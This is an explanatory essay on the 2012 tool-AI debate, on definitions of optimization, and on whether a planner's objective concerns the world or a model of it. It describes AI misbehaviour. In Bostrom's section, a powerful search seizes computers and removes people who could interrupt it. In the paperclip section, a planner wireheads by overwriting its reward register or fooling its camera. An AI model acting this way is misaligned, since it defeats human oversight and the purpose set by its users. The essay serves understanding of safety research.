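# Whether computing a plan for a goal is already pursuing that goal

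## What was proposed in 2012, and how was it answered?

Tool AI is a proposed kind of artificial intelligence that works out a course of action and shows it to a person, who decides what to do with it. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, coined the term in 2012 while criticizing the Singularity Institute (SI), a research charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. He contrasted the tool with an agent, which computes the best action and then takes it, and argued that the tool would be much safer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at SI, answered that a tool as powerful as Karnofsky had in mind would pose most of the same design problems as an agent. Some readers went further, holding that a machine that can find good plans for problems of every kind already has a goal, so leaving people to carry out the plans gives little protection.

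### The parts of a planner

A route planner on a phone has nearly all the parts that the dispute is about. The user enters a destination. The program has a map with road lengths and traffic estimates, which it uses to predict how long a given route would take. The map and estimates are its world-model. The program then searches, which here means that it generates candidate routes, scores each one and keeps the best it has found. The scoring rule is the objective. If the rule scores outcomes with numbers, such as minutes on the road with fewer counting as better, it is also a utility function. A planner is any procedure that takes a goal and a model of the world and returns a course of action, whether the goal is reaching the airport or curing a disease.

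The report shown to the user contains the route and the predicted results of following it, such as an arrival time. Execution is driving the route, which a person does when the planner runs on a phone. A self-driving car could run the same search with the same objective and then drive the route itself. In the terms used in 2012, the car would be an agent and the phone would be a tool.

The debate uses two looser terms, "optimizer" and "pursuing a goal." An optimizer is a process that picks out, or brings about, things that rank high on some objective. Definitions differ on whether picking out is enough, which matters because a route planner picks out a short drive but doesn't bring one about unless somebody drives it. Pursuing a goal is a stronger notion, which means being disposed to bring the goal about, including by trying again or changing course when blocked. A driver who meets a closed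 bridge and looks for another road is pursuing the goal of getting home, but the phone that planned the first route and then went idle does not seem to be.

### The conversation of 2011

Karnofsky discussed the idea with Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who supported SI, a year before publishing it. Their transcript (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011) begins with a phone call on 10 May 2011 and continues with emails through late June.

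On the phone, Karnofsky suggested that anyone who could design a computer to calculate how the world would look after various actions could also design it to report the results instead of acting on them. Tallinn worried about the calculating rather than the reporting, because a powerful enough program might grab resources to produce or check its answer. Karnofsky wrote back with a comparison to arithmetic, where computers overtook people almost at once by running procedures that people already understood, only faster and more reliably. If researchers came to understand equally well how to turn data into predictions, he argued, they could program that in too. The machine would then predict far better than any human, without ever having permission to rewrite its own code or acquire hardware.

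By 15 May he had chosen Google Maps as his model. The user states a goal, the program returns instructions and helps the user picture where they lead, and the user can add constraints and ask again. Tallinn doubted that such programs form a clearly defined class, because an oracle (a system that answers questions) might have an implicit goal, such as maximizing the probability that its answer is true, and nearly every AI program has sub-functions explicitly designed to maximize something.

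Karnofsky responded on 18 May with a short piece of pseudocode, an outline of a program in roughly the form a programmer would write it. He called the system the Google Maps AGI, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a computer far more intelligent than people in every relevant way.

The first line builds a utility function from what the user has typed. Karnofsky described this step as a human-quality ability to understand what a speaker wants. The program then loops through a fixed list of all possible actions. It passes each action and a fixed set of data to `prediction_function`, which returns an expected outcome, and the utility function converts that outcome into a number. If the number is the highest so far, the program stores it along with the action. After the loop, the last line passes the highest-scoring action to `report`, which splits the action into parts and displays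 predictions for different times and under different assumptions.

The program uses data D, a prediction function f and a utility function U. It finds the action a that maximizes U(f(a, D)), then displays a along with facts about f(a, D). It does not carry out the action. The loop increases only the stored record, a number in the computer's memory.

Karnofsky thought that only the prediction function needed abilities beyond those of present people and computers, and he imagined creating it by copying the human method of prediction onto better hardware. When he asked Tallinn which function worried him, Tallinn named the prediction function. Tallinn later compared it to a rug with all the potential problems swept under it, because the system was by definition an AGI and whatever made AGI dangerous had to be in that function. Karnofsky replied that comparing several courses of action requires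 estimating the effects of each without carrying it out. He said that people do this in their heads, and he saw no way for a calculation on D to interfere with the world.

Neither man considered the system harmless. Karnofsky called it enormously dangerous because of what its owner could do with it. It would help its user get whatever the user wanted, and he expected an unethical owner to go straight for control of the world. Tallinn pressed him on how little extra code would turn the planner into something that acts, but their remaining disagreement was about likelihoods. Tallinn accepted that the Google Maps AGI was possible. But Karnofsky's case seemed to him to require that the first AGI would be of this kind, would have no side effects, and would never be used to build an AGI of another kind. He gave that combination a probability of less than 10 percent, and probably less than 1 percent.

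### Karnofsky's objection

Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell would not recommend SI to donors. He posted the piece on 11 May on LessWrong, a discussion site where many of SI's supporters wrote. In his summary, SI's central worry was that an AGI would probably have a utility function and enough power to reshape the world to fit it. SI therefore thought somebody had to design a "Friendly" utility function, one in reasonable harmony with human wishes, before the first AGI ran. Karnofsky objected that switching on an AGI designed to be Friendly would have more than a 90 percent chance of ending in disaster, even if 100 of the best-qualified people had checked the argument for the design. He also objected that SI had overlooked a safer thing to build.

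Karnofsky wrote that Google Maps scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one in a form the user can easily understand. The user can take that route, change the settings or ignore it. He granted that one could fit a utility function to the program's behavior, as one can to any behavior, but he saw no single parameter that the whole program is driven to maximize, and hence no reason for it to trick anyone. He thought other software worked the same way. Watson, the IBM system that played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, spoke its answers on television, but it could just as well have listed its top candidates with a score for each.

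He then put the contrast as two sets of instructions, both of which begin by calculating which action A would maximize parameter P, given an existing data set D. A tool's next step is to summarize the calculation for the user, including what A is, what it would probably cause along the way and which other actions score well. An agent's next step is to execute A. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can choose either second step. Karnofsky argued that the tool version is never instructed to maximize P, only to calculate what would maximize it and summarize the result. He called it "a category error" to describe such a program as wanting something, and he saw no reason to expect deception in the summary.

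The argument depends on that separability. Karnofsky believed that practically all modern software has it. He was less sure about AGI, but it seemed to him intuitively, without high confidence, that intelligence inherently involves listing possible actions and scoring them before taking any.

Karnofsky also anticipated several replies. Some people expected AGI to come from a program that rewrites its own code, and thought such a program would have to be an agent. He answered that a tool could take part in a self-improvement process that stops after a set number of rounds and yields a new tool. Others had told him that scoring plans well requires gathering data, which is already a kind of action. His tool treats the data D as fixed. If more data would help, it can suggest gathering it and give reasons, and people can gradually give it more freedom as they see its suggestions work out. Another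 possible objection was that rivals might build agents anyway to gain an edge, but he doubted that anyone so reckless would use SI's safety theory either.

Karnofsky was bothered that SI had written almost nothing on the subject. In its papers, SI seemed to assume that an AGI would be an agent. The closest thing to an answer he found was an earlier post by Yudkowsky, who wrote that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think." Yudkowsky argued that finding the right answer among all possible responses takes a powerful optimization process, and so does planning what to learn. Karnofsky found this vague and thought it ignored modern software, which also finds answers and does so in tool mode. Luke Muehlhauser, SI's executive director, read a draft of the critique and conceded that SI had not addressed the tool question in clear argumentative writing.

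### Is a tool an oracle?

People around SI already called question-answering machines oracles, but Karnofsky insisted that he meant something else. He had encountered two descriptions of an oracle. In the first, people keep an AI with an unfriendly utility function in a box and hope to control it by coercion. In the second, designers give the AI a utility function so well made that it wants to answer helpfully, which he considered about as hard as Friendliness itself. Both descriptions assume a machine with a motive. His tool has none, so it needs neither confinement nor a friendly utility function. He had been less strict about the distinction in 2011, when Tallinn asked whether the Google Maps AGI had to contain an oracle and Karnofsky answered that he thought of it as a form of oracle.

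Readers soon disputed the boundary, largely under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2* (2012), a post that reprinted the objection for separate discussion. One reader said that "oracle" had always meant an AI whose utility function is to answer questions, and that only Karnofsky thought the standard meaning was a hostile AI in a box. Another replied that Karnofsky was distinguishing his idea from both kinds of oracle, so the idea would stand even if he had the usage wrong. A defender of the idea suggested thinking of a tool as a decision procedure with no utility function. In the simplest case, it takes a list of options with a value for each and returns the number of the option with the highest value. People supply new inputs for each run and decide what to do with the output.

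One reader answered this suggestion with the strong form of the case against tools. The reader argued that a program that solves one kind of problem by a well-understood method is merely a narrow AI. A program that solves problems in general "must have the goal" of finding whichever action scores highest on the utility function that people feed in, which makes it an oracle after all. If such a system is given a problem hard enough that it needs more resources, the reader continued, it will get out through any hole in its box. The argument depends mostly on the word "must", which the reader did not separately justify. Under Karnofsky's original post, another commenter condensed what they took to be SI's position into a variation on Arthur C. Clarke's line about technology and magic: any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent. That commenter did not endorse the claim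 and asked SI to prove it as a theorem.

Part of this disagreement is over definitions. *Tool AI*, LessWrong's reference entry on the subject, defines a tool as a system that doesn't act or pursue goals of its own. Karnofsky's two instruction sets define it by its last step, which is to report a plan rather than carry it out. Readers who tried to explain the difference between tool and agent without using either word divided in the same way. One thought it depended on whose goals the machine serves. Another thought that was irrelevant, and that the difference was whether the machine carries out its plan or reports it. The two definitions would classify a machine differently if it only ever reported but had goals of its own, and Karnofsky and his critics disagreed about whether such a machine is possible.

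### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky published his answer on 12 June 2012 and addressed only this objection. He called the proposal a non-self-modifying planning oracle, meaning a system that answers questions with plans and does not modify its own code. Calling it an oracle already adopts the view of the readers who took a tool to be one.

Karnofsky had suggested that a tool-AGI could make SI's research on Friendliness moot. Yudkowsky first answered that a planning oracle and an agent would be much more alike inside than outside. Both need a predictive model of the world and a way to find the user in that model. Giving up self-modification would remove one dimension of the problem and leave the rest, so he would want mostly the same team for either project. Muehlhauser (2012), in *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, put this point first when he summed up the article in July. He wrote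 that whichever kind of system people build, they need specialists who can read a mathematical specification and see what it would do in the real world.

Yudkowsky next argued that planning oracles have their own traps, which are hard to see in plain English. "Just make suggestions" sounds safe because a listener imagines a person making suggestions. A formal version has to spell out roughly these steps: model the user and the universe, predict how closely the user's beliefs will match reality, and select an explanation on that basis. Taking this pseudocode at face value, he counted four components that he called "magical", meaning only that nobody had yet specified how they worked.

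Two of the four components are an understanding of what the user wants and a world-model that predicts what each action would lead to. The third is planning. Karnofsky's loop runs through every possible action, which no real planner can do. To build a route program, Yudkowsky would start with a method such as A* search, which explores a road network using an estimate of the distance remaining. If that ran too slowly, he would try a weighted version, which guarantees only a route whose length is within a known factor of the shortest. The result then depends on the details of the algorithm as well as on the objective. The algorithm would matter more for open-ended problems, because the answer would also depend on which sorts of plan the machine could easily invent in the time it had. He added that beating human planners may take original research, and gave the Rubik's Cube as an example. The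 fourth component is the function that explains the plan to the user, and Yudkowsky expected attempts to specify it to fail in new ways.

He replied to the charge of neglect by saying that tool AI had never been the obvious answer. John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, had not found it obvious, and the leading textbook spent three and a half pages on AI risk without mentioning it. He also rejected Karnofsky's claim to Tallinn that software naturally takes the form of suggestions to people. Computers reallocate memory and cars change the fuel mix without anyone's approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People overlook such software because they notice only the programs they interact with. These examples seriously weaken the claim that tools are the default, but they don't address whether a tool is safer where somebody chooses to build one.

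Yudkowsky finished by arguing for full-time specialists. He thought that whether to build a planning oracle at all was a technical judgement, which depended on exactly what people gain by requiring a human to approve plans. He had thought about this a good deal, but admitted that he had not made much progress on stating it precisely.

The four points concern how hard a planning oracle is to specify and who is competent to do it. None asserts that the oracle would have preferences about the world, let alone act on them. A comment elsewhere in the discussion is closer to the readers' slogan. It is probably Yudkowsky's own, since it makes the same contrast between English and mathematics and uses the same example, the AI theorist Marcus Hutter and his model of an ideal agent, AIXI. The writer argued that an advanced tool that goes wrong is "mostly indistinguishable" from an advanced agent that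 goes wrong, because the faulty mathematics is the same under either label. But the writer did not mean to "completely deny the existence of a safety differential", and called the matter complicated. This line of reply therefore disputes at most the size of the safety advantage Karnofsky claimed. Karnofsky answered under the article by trying to turn AIXI into a tool, and the two did not reach agreement.

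### Where the disagreement lies

Most of the disagreement between the two sides is about some part of Karnofsky's program. The loop compares outcomes and keeps the one that scores highest, which one side considers a preference and the other a calculation. The utility function scores predicted outcomes, and it matters whether that gives the planner an objective about the world or only about the contents of its world-model. The program produces its report after the loop, so nothing in the pseudocode scores what the user will read. A program that also used the objective to choose the report's wording would be a different machine. A commenter under *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* noticed that even the prediction function is ambiguous on this point, since it could estimate what happens if people carry out the action or what happens if the program outputs it.

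The plan itself may also do harm when people follow it, even if no part of the planner has any goals. And a prediction function good enough for hard problems may have to run experiments or write new programs, in which case the system takes some actions before it reports a plan.

The pseudocode leaves two questions open. The first is what a system needs, beyond giving an outcome its top score, in order to want that outcome. The second is whether today's AI systems meet Karnofsky's condition that programmers can separate the calculation from what follows. He had in mind programs that engineers write, with the calculation in one place and the output in another. Developers now train the most capable AI systems on data, and nobody writes their planning step or marks where it ends. Researchers would need experiments to find out whether these systems keep planning, judging and pursuing separate.

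## Does searching for the best plan mean preferring its outcome?

In 2012 the claim that a powerful planner must have a goal appeared mostly in single sentences. As an argument, it needs four premises:

1. A planner that can handle hard problems of every kind has to search, because no ready-made method covers them all.
2. Searching requires a ranking of outcomes, because otherwise the planner couldn't tell a better candidate from a worse one.
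3. A ranking of outcomes is a preference.
4. Whatever acts on a preference pursues a goal.

The conclusion is that any planner powerful enough to be useful pursues a goal, whether or not people let it carry out its plans. This could be called the identity argument, since it equates planning for a goal with pursuing it.

Nobody in the 2012 exchange wrote out this list, but parts of it predate the exchange. The first two premises resemble Yudkowsky's argument in *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), the post that Karnofsky found vague. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on question-answering machines, condenses that argument. According to the entry, few of the many things an oracle could believe are correct, so if it believes the correct ones, some method must have selected them. The entry concludes that this method is an optimization process, which has a goal by definition.

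The words "by definition" replace the third and fourth premises. The derivation also produces a peculiar goal, to believe correct things. If a user asks such an oracle how to cure a disease, the derivation doesn't give the oracle any goal about the disease.

The first two premises are reasonable for the planners in dispute. Some planners use a formula and never compare alternatives, but nobody has a formula for solving problems in general. A search that stops at the first candidate to pass a test still ranks candidates, but only as pass or fail.

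The argument is flawed because "preference" changes meaning between the third premise and the fourth. The third premise is true if a preference is an ordering that some procedure uses to compare outcomes. The fourth requires a preference to move its owner to bring about the top outcome. A travel agent who ranks hotels by how well they suit a client has a preference in the first sense, but may not care at all where the client stays. "Acts on" is also ambiguous. A planner acts on its ranking when it returns the top item, but the fourth premise is plausible only for a system that acts to make the top outcome happen.

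### One program and three routes

Suppose three routes lead to an airport, and a short program scores each route and returns the one with the highest score. The user chooses the scoring rule. To minimize time or tolls, the program puts a minus sign in front of the number, so the fastest or cheapest route scores highest.

| Route | Minutes | Toll | Score for least time | Score for lowest toll | Score for most time |
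|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River road | 7 | 0 | −7 | 0 | 7 |
| Tunnel | 5 | 6 | −5 | −6 | 5 |
| Bridge | 8 | 1 | −8 | −1 | 8 |

The program returns the tunnel when the user asks for the least time, the river road for the lowest toll, and the bridge for the most time. The bridge is slower than the river road and has a higher toll, so nobody who dislikes delay and tolls would choose it, however they weighed one against the other. The program returns the bridge for a passenger who wants time to finish a podcast, using the same code that finds the fastest route with only a minus sign changed.

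The code on its own therefore doesn't rank the routes, though it has a place where a ranking can be supplied. It does break ties. If all three routes score the same, a loop like Karnofsky's keeps the first one it meets, so the river road wins every tie, but it would be odd to call this a preference for that route.

A defender of the identity argument can reply that the claim was always about the code with an objective loaded, not the bare code. This is a better case, because once the user has asked for the least time, the running program ranks the tunnel first, the river road second and the bridge last. We can also use the ranking to predict what the program would do with different inputs. If somebody deletes the tunnel from the list and runs the program again, it will return the river road. The loaded program therefore does have a preference, in the thin sense used in the third premise.

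The program still lacks most of what people expect of something that wants a quick trip. If the tunnel closes a minute after the program finishes, it does nothing until somebody runs it again. The user can also reverse its objective without resistance, because the program only scores three routes and doesn't consider ways to stop the user from changing the settings.

If a self-driving car reran the same search, with the same objective, whenever road conditions changed, it would turn around at the closed tunnel. Both machines rank the routes the same way, so the ranking can't be what makes the car pursue a quick trip to the airport.

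### How A* search works

The three-route program checks every option, which is hopeless on a real road network. A* search, the method Yudkowsky would have tried first, avoids this by building routes one junction at a time. For each junction it has reached, it adds two numbers:

f = g + h

Here g is the time from the start to the junction, and h is an estimate of the time from there to the destination. The program keeps a list of junctions it has reached but not yet explored. It repeatedly takes the one with the lowest f and follows the roads leading out of it. The program stops when the destination has the lowest f. If h never overestimates the remaining time, the route the program has found is the quickest.

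In the airport example, suppose that each route passes one junction. The river junction is 3 minutes from the start, with an estimated 3 to go, so its f is 6. The tunnel entrance is 4 minutes away with an estimated 1 to go, for an f of 5, and the bridge is 2 minutes away with an estimated 6 to go, for an f of 8. The program explores the tunnel first and reaches the airport at 5 minutes. Neither of the other junctions can lead to a faster route, so it stops without working out the rest of the river or bridge route.

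Now suppose the map data show a jam in the tunnel that the estimate had left out, so the last stretch takes 4 minutes instead of 1. The tunnel route now takes 8 minutes. The river junction, at 6 minutes, is now the most promising entry on the list, so the program goes back to it, finds that the river road reaches the airport in 7 minutes, and returns that route.

The best evidence for the identity argument in an ordinary route planner is that the search changes course when the path it is exploring starts to look less promising. Exploring a junction also takes computing time, so the program acts on its choice of where to look as well as ranking the possibilities. But it is pursuing an answer. It can only explore one junction or another, and the obstacles it meets are numbers in its map data. A real traffic jam that appears after the search has ended has no effect on the program.

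Weighted A*, Yudkowsky's faster alternative, multiplies h by a number above 1. With a weight of 1.5, its guarantee would allow it to return a seven-minute route when the best route takes five minutes. Someone who inferred the program's objective only from the routes it returned could therefore get it wrong.

### What counts as an optimizer

The simplest way to define an optimizer is by its results. On this definition, a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity ends up much higher than it would have if the system were absent or acted randomly. Filan, in *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, objected that this definition is too broad. A bottle cap makes water far more likely to stay in the bottle, but the cap is only a rigid object that somebody designed for the purpose. Filan conceded that Yudkowsky's version of the definition excludes bottle caps, because a cap is easier to describe as a rigid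 object than as an optimizer. He therefore added the example of his own liver. It is complicated, and he would earn nothing without it, but it would be absurd to conclude that it is optimizing his bank balance.

Filan later argued that the definition also leaves out real optimizers. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* adapts a thought experiment that philosophers use to question whether people are responsible only for what they could have avoided. In a typical case, a person does something by choice, but a hidden device would have forced the same act if the person had chosen otherwise. Similarly, a phone could have a backup that displays the tunnel route if the search crashes. The phone is still searching when the search works, even though the driver would see the same route without it.

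Filan wanted a definition based on what happens inside a system, and Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) proposed one in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or similar things for those that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. A bottle cap is not an optimizer under this definition because it runs no search, but planning algorithms are among the paper's examples of optimizers. The paper is mainly about whether training might produce a neural network that is itself an optimizer.

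A route planner is an optimizer under this definition. The paper also uses "pursue a goal" to mean optimizing for something, which seems to grant the identity argument's conclusion, but this choice of words doesn't change how the planner behaves. The paper is more careful about behavior. The concern there is optimization toward "some coherent but unsafe objective", and a footnote explains that the authors assume search gives a system enough structure for coherent objectives to be expected. They consider the assumption reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for such objectives, and the identity argument requires it to be sufficient.

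Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, responded that "optimizer" covers two sorts of process. A selection process can try and evaluate any of the options, and only its final choice matters. A control process gets a single path through the world, and each step affects which steps are possible later. Demski's standard example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which can't fly many trajectories and keep the best one, so it has to correct its course as it goes.

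A route planner on a phone performs selection. A self-driving car performs control and may use selection inside it, as a chess program does when it searches many possible moves before making one it can't take back. Demski thought that putting a search inside a controller is the best way known to make a powerful controller, which helps explain why people confuse the two. But he judged a selection process by whether it finds high-scoring options within its model, and a controller by whether it gets results in its real surroundings.

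The missile is a problem for the identity argument. As Demski describes it, a missile may track its target with a simple world-model and steer by explicit formulas, without searching. It would then have no goal in the sense that Hubinger and colleagues use, even though it pursues an aircraft that tries to get away. The phone does search, but it doesn't pursue the outcome it ranks first, so search and pursuit can each occur without the other.

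Demski noticed that a good search algorithm involves some control, because each evaluation takes computing time and the algorithm has to choose well which option to look at next, as A* does when it chooses a junction. He ended the post still somewhat confused about the distinction, and suggested that it might separate two ways of analyzing a system more than two types of system.

In *The ground of optimization*, Flint (2020) defines an optimizing system as a physical system that tends to move from a wide range of starting conditions toward a small set of target conditions, even when something disturbs it on the way. The definition doesn't mention internal search. A ball in a valley qualifies in a weak sense. If somebody pushes it partway up the slope, it will still roll to the bottom, but a fence would stop it. A robot tasked with getting the ball down can lift it over the fence, so the system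 that includes the robot withstands more kinds of disturbance. Billiard balls don't qualify, because a nudge to one ball changes where they all come to rest.

One of Flint's examples is a program that calculates the square root of 2. It starts with a guess x and repeatedly adjusts x to reduce (x² − 2)², which is zero when x² is 2. Starting from 1, the slope of this function is −4, and the program moves a thousandth of that amount in the opposite direction, to 1.004. It continues until the slope is almost zero. If somebody changes the guess halfway through, the program continues from the new number and, given enough time, reaches the same answer. This doesn't always work, since a negative guess would lead it to minus the square root of 2.

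The three-route program doesn't recover in this way. Suppose it has checked the river road and the tunnel, and has stored the tunnel as the best so far with a score of −5. Somebody then replaces that record with the river road and its score of −7. The program checks the bridge, finds that its score of −8 is lower than −7, and returns the river road without rechecking the tunnel. A program can therefore search and rank without qualifying as an optimizing system, at least against this disturbance.

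Even the square-root program has a modest target, which Flint describes as a state of the computer in which certain memory cells hold the right answer. A route planner that repaired its own errors would similarly have a good route in memory as its target. A system whose target is a car at the airport has to include whatever moves the car. A driver, a phone and a car together form such a system if the driver follows the phone's new directions after missing a turn. A self-driving car would be such a system without a driver.

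Flint thought the question of which part of a system is the real optimizer often has no answer. In Filan's liver example, he counted the person earning money as part of an optimizing system and the liver as a part that the system needs. A system that reaches airports may likewise need the phone, but that doesn't mean the phone by itself is pursuing the goal of reaching an airport. Flint also treated goal-directed agents as a narrower class than optimizing systems. He counted a tree that regrows after somebody cuts it down as an optimizing system, but not as a goal-directed agent.

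The definition of an optimizer remains unsettled. In a later review of his own post, Filan wrote that as far as he knew, nobody had found a definition that avoids his counterexamples and lets people recognize an optimizer from how it works. Dovetail, a research group on agents and optimization, treats agents as a special kind of optimizing process, one that is "trying" to make changes in a way that a ball rolling into a valley is not. The group's wiki page *Defining optimization* lists an exact definition of optimization among its core research problems. If researchers can't yet say exactly what an optimizer is, the step from "this program optimizes" to "this program pursues a goal" needs its own argument.

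### Bostrom on powerful search

The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered a different argument against tool AI in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about machines far more intelligent than people. He began with the best case for tools. People feel safe with Excel partly because it has no ambitions, and he asked why an oracle couldn't return a plan the way Excel returns the sum of a column, without any preference about its output or how people use it.

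Bostrom's answer depended on how the software is written. In the classical method, programmers understand a task well enough to spell out the steps. When nobody understands the task that well, they can instead write a formal test of success and run a search for something that passes it. Bostrom noted that simple versions of this were already common and harmless. He expected danger only when the search became extremely powerful and general.

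He then described two ways the search could go wrong. First, it might find a solution that passes the test in a way nobody intended, which could do harm even if the machine only reports it and people carry it out. Second, while the search is running, a sophisticated program might plan how to conduct it, including which areas to explore first, what data to gather and how to use its computing resources. If the program is powerful enough, it might find that the best way to complete the search begins with acquiring more computers and getting rid of people who could interrupt it. Bostrom wrote that catastrophe could follow when the software carries out such a plan.

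He supported the first of these worries with experiments in which a program evolves electronic circuits by testing many designs on real hardware. One search had to produce an oscillator without a capacitor, which engineers would normally consider essential. Researchers who examined the winning design at first concluded that it shouldn't work. It turned out to use the tracks on its circuit board as an aerial, picking up signals from nearby personal computers and amplifying them. No part of this process wanted to build a radio. The search kept whatever passed the test, and because the test used physical circuits in a room full of computers, a circuit that amplified the computers' signals could pass.

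Bostrom's argument is stronger than the identity argument because it doesn't equate ranking a plan highly with wanting its outcome. He claimed only that powerful search may lead to agent-like behavior that nobody planned. The route planner shows where that could happen. A* already decides where to look next and acts on that decision, and it is harmless partly because its options are limited to junctions on a map. If they included renting more computers, the same kind of decision would have effects outside the calculation. The danger therefore depends both on how well the program searches and on what it can do in order to search. Bostrom's wording reflects this, because the catastrophe he describes requires the program to execute a plan.

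Bostrom concluded that it might be better to build an agent on purpose. A well-designed agent would keep its values separate from its beliefs, so people would know where to look for the criteria behind its choices. But this advantage comes from having an explicit objective, which a tool can also have. Karnofsky's outline, for example, gives the utility function its own line. Bostrom's point applies more strongly to whatever criterion the program uses to manage its own search, which the outline doesn't mention.

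### Are search processes and goals the same?

In an online reading group on the book, one participant understood Bostrom to be arguing that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal, and asked whether the two were basically the same. Another answered from experience with constraint solvers, programs that look for a solution meeting a list of conditions. When that participant paused a solver halfway through, the next few steps were easy to predict, even though the final answer was not. The participant thought an agent would be harder to predict because its behavior also depends on a state it carries over a long time.

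Others doubted that asking about goals was useful, since one can describe almost anything as having a goal, even a nuclear bomb, whose goal would be to explode. One participant argued that if everything has a goal and goals are dangerous, then everything is dangerous, which is false, so some systems must have no goals. Another instead rejected the claim that goals are dangerous, saying they become so only when they conflict with human lives and are backed by enough power.

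Hubinger and colleagues define a system's behavioral objective as the objective its behavior appears to optimize, and they grant that even a brick arguably has one. The brick's objective can give a score of 1 to whatever the brick in fact does and 0 to everything else. The brick then gets a perfect score in every situation, but we learn nothing about the brick from its score. An objective like this can be assigned to anything, so if "a planner has a goal" means no more than this, the claim is true but uninformative.

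Part of the identity argument still has content despite this objection. An objective fitted to the airport program's last answer, with 1 for displaying the tunnel and 0 for anything else, would be useless once the tunnel was off the list. The objective the program actually uses, the fewest minutes, correctly predicts that it will switch to the river road. The loaded program differs from a brick in this way, so the third premise has real content when it attributes a ranking to the program. But this prediction is only about what the program will display. To support the fourth premise, the ranking would also have to predict what the program does when the driver ignores the display, and the program does nothing then.

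One member of the reading group proposed a stricter definition, in which a goal is a set of states that a process tends to move the world toward. By that definition, Google Maps has the goal of arranging the pixels on the user's screen to show the shortest route. The goal covers almost nothing else, not even whether the user makes the trip. A better search would improve the route shown without extending the goal beyond the screen, unless the search itself could act there.

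## Is the planner's objective about the world or about a model of it?

A route planner scores predictions that it makes from a map. If the map still shows a bridge that collapsed last week, the planner may rank the route over that bridge first. It seems to minimize the travel time predicted from the map rather than the actual travel time. If so, the identity argument has a problem even before the step from ranking to pursuing, because the planner's ranking is not about the world.

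The 2012 LessWrong post *Tool for maximizing paperclips vs a paperclip maximizer* argued against the critics of tool AI that a tool for maximizing paperclips would maximize a counter in its model of the world, not paperclips in the real world. The post compared the paperclip maximizer, an imaginary machine often used in AI safety discussions that cares only about how many paperclips exist, with software that engineers know how to write. The tool would have a world-model with a paperclip counter defined inside it, and a problem-solving part would search for whatever made the counter's output highest.

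In the comments, the author applied the same idea to crossing a stretch of terrain. The software has a perceiver, which builds and updates a map, and a solver, which searches the map for the path that scores best on a mixture of discomfort, time and risk of death. The solver works on the whole map at once, in high-level terms such as paths. The author thought nobody could connect it directly to the world, or even to a detailed physics simulation, because it is too hard to define a comfortable path when the car itself is made of atoms. Engineers can show the solver's answer to a person or send it to motors. With motors and sensors, the tool affects the world without a human in between, but the solver still does the same calculation on the same kind of map.

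The author said the tool lacks "real world intentionality." When commenters asked what that meant, the author gave the example of parents, who want their children to be safe and would not settle for a false belief that they are. A true paperclip maximizer would similarly reject a plan to alter its own senses so that they registered more paperclips, since the plan would produce none. The author claimed that this plan is a valid solution for the tool. Researchers call this kind of self-deception wireheading, after rats that neglected to eat because they could press a lever to stimulate the pleasure centers of their brains.

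### Three things a planner could count

Whether wireheading is a valid solution depends on exactly what the search scores, and the post is vague about that. Suppose a planner has a camera and keeps its paperclip count in a memory register, and its world-model is detailed enough to include both. It is comparing three plans:

| Plan | Paperclips in the predicted world | Paperclips the camera would show | Number the register would hold |
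|---|---|---|---|
| Run a factory | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Put a photograph of paperclips in front of the camera | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Overwrite the register | 0 | 0 | 9,999 |

A planner that scores plans by the first column chooses to run the factory. One that uses the second column chooses the photograph, and one that uses the third chooses to overwrite the register. All three work entirely through a model, but only the second and third wirehead.

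Karnofsky's 2011 program uses the first kind of score if its utility function counts paperclips, because it applies that function to the predicted outcome. A plan to overwrite the register scores zero, because the program evaluates it with its current utility function and the predicted future contains no paperclips. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) describes the same arrangement as an elegant solution to wireheading. The agent simulates the likely results of different courses of action and evaluates each with its current reward function, so it has nothing to gain from changing that function.

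The post is therefore wrong about this kind of tool, but it does identify a real limitation. Even the first column contains only predictions. If the factory would jam after 200 paperclips, the planner still gives it a score of 1,000, and no planner can use the true results because nobody has them in advance. The paperclip maximizer, which the post treats as the real thing, has the same limitation. Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*, defines it as an agent that takes whichever action it expects to produce the most paperclips. It also chooses by consulting a model, so relying on a model can't be what separates it from the tool.

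One commenter argued that a paperclip maximizer would resist wireheading because it would discount readings from any sensor that it had caused to misreport the true state of the world. The author asked how the maximizer could define the true state. It doesn't need to, because it can compare the number of paperclips its model predicts with the sensor reading its model predicts. But the model must then represent paperclips separately from sensor readings. AIXI, the most exactly specified agent in the 2012 debate, has no such separate representation.

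### Karnofsky and Yudkowsky on AIXI

At each step AIXI, Marcus Hutter's ideal agent, takes an action and receives an observation, which includes a number called the reward. To predict what comes next, it considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far in response to its actions. Shorter programs count for more, and a program n bits long gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ (Hibbard 2011, *Model-based Utility Functions*). AIXI takes the action with the highest expected reward, averaged over these weighted programs.

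Suppose only two programs fit the observations, one 10 bits long and the other 12. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/4,096, a ratio of four to one, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80 and 20 percent. If the shorter program predicts a reward of 1 for pulling a lever and the longer one predicts 0, the expected reward is 0.8. AIXI would choose the lever over a button for which both programs predict a reward of 0.5. The full definition sums over infinitely many programs and covers many future steps, so no computer can run it.

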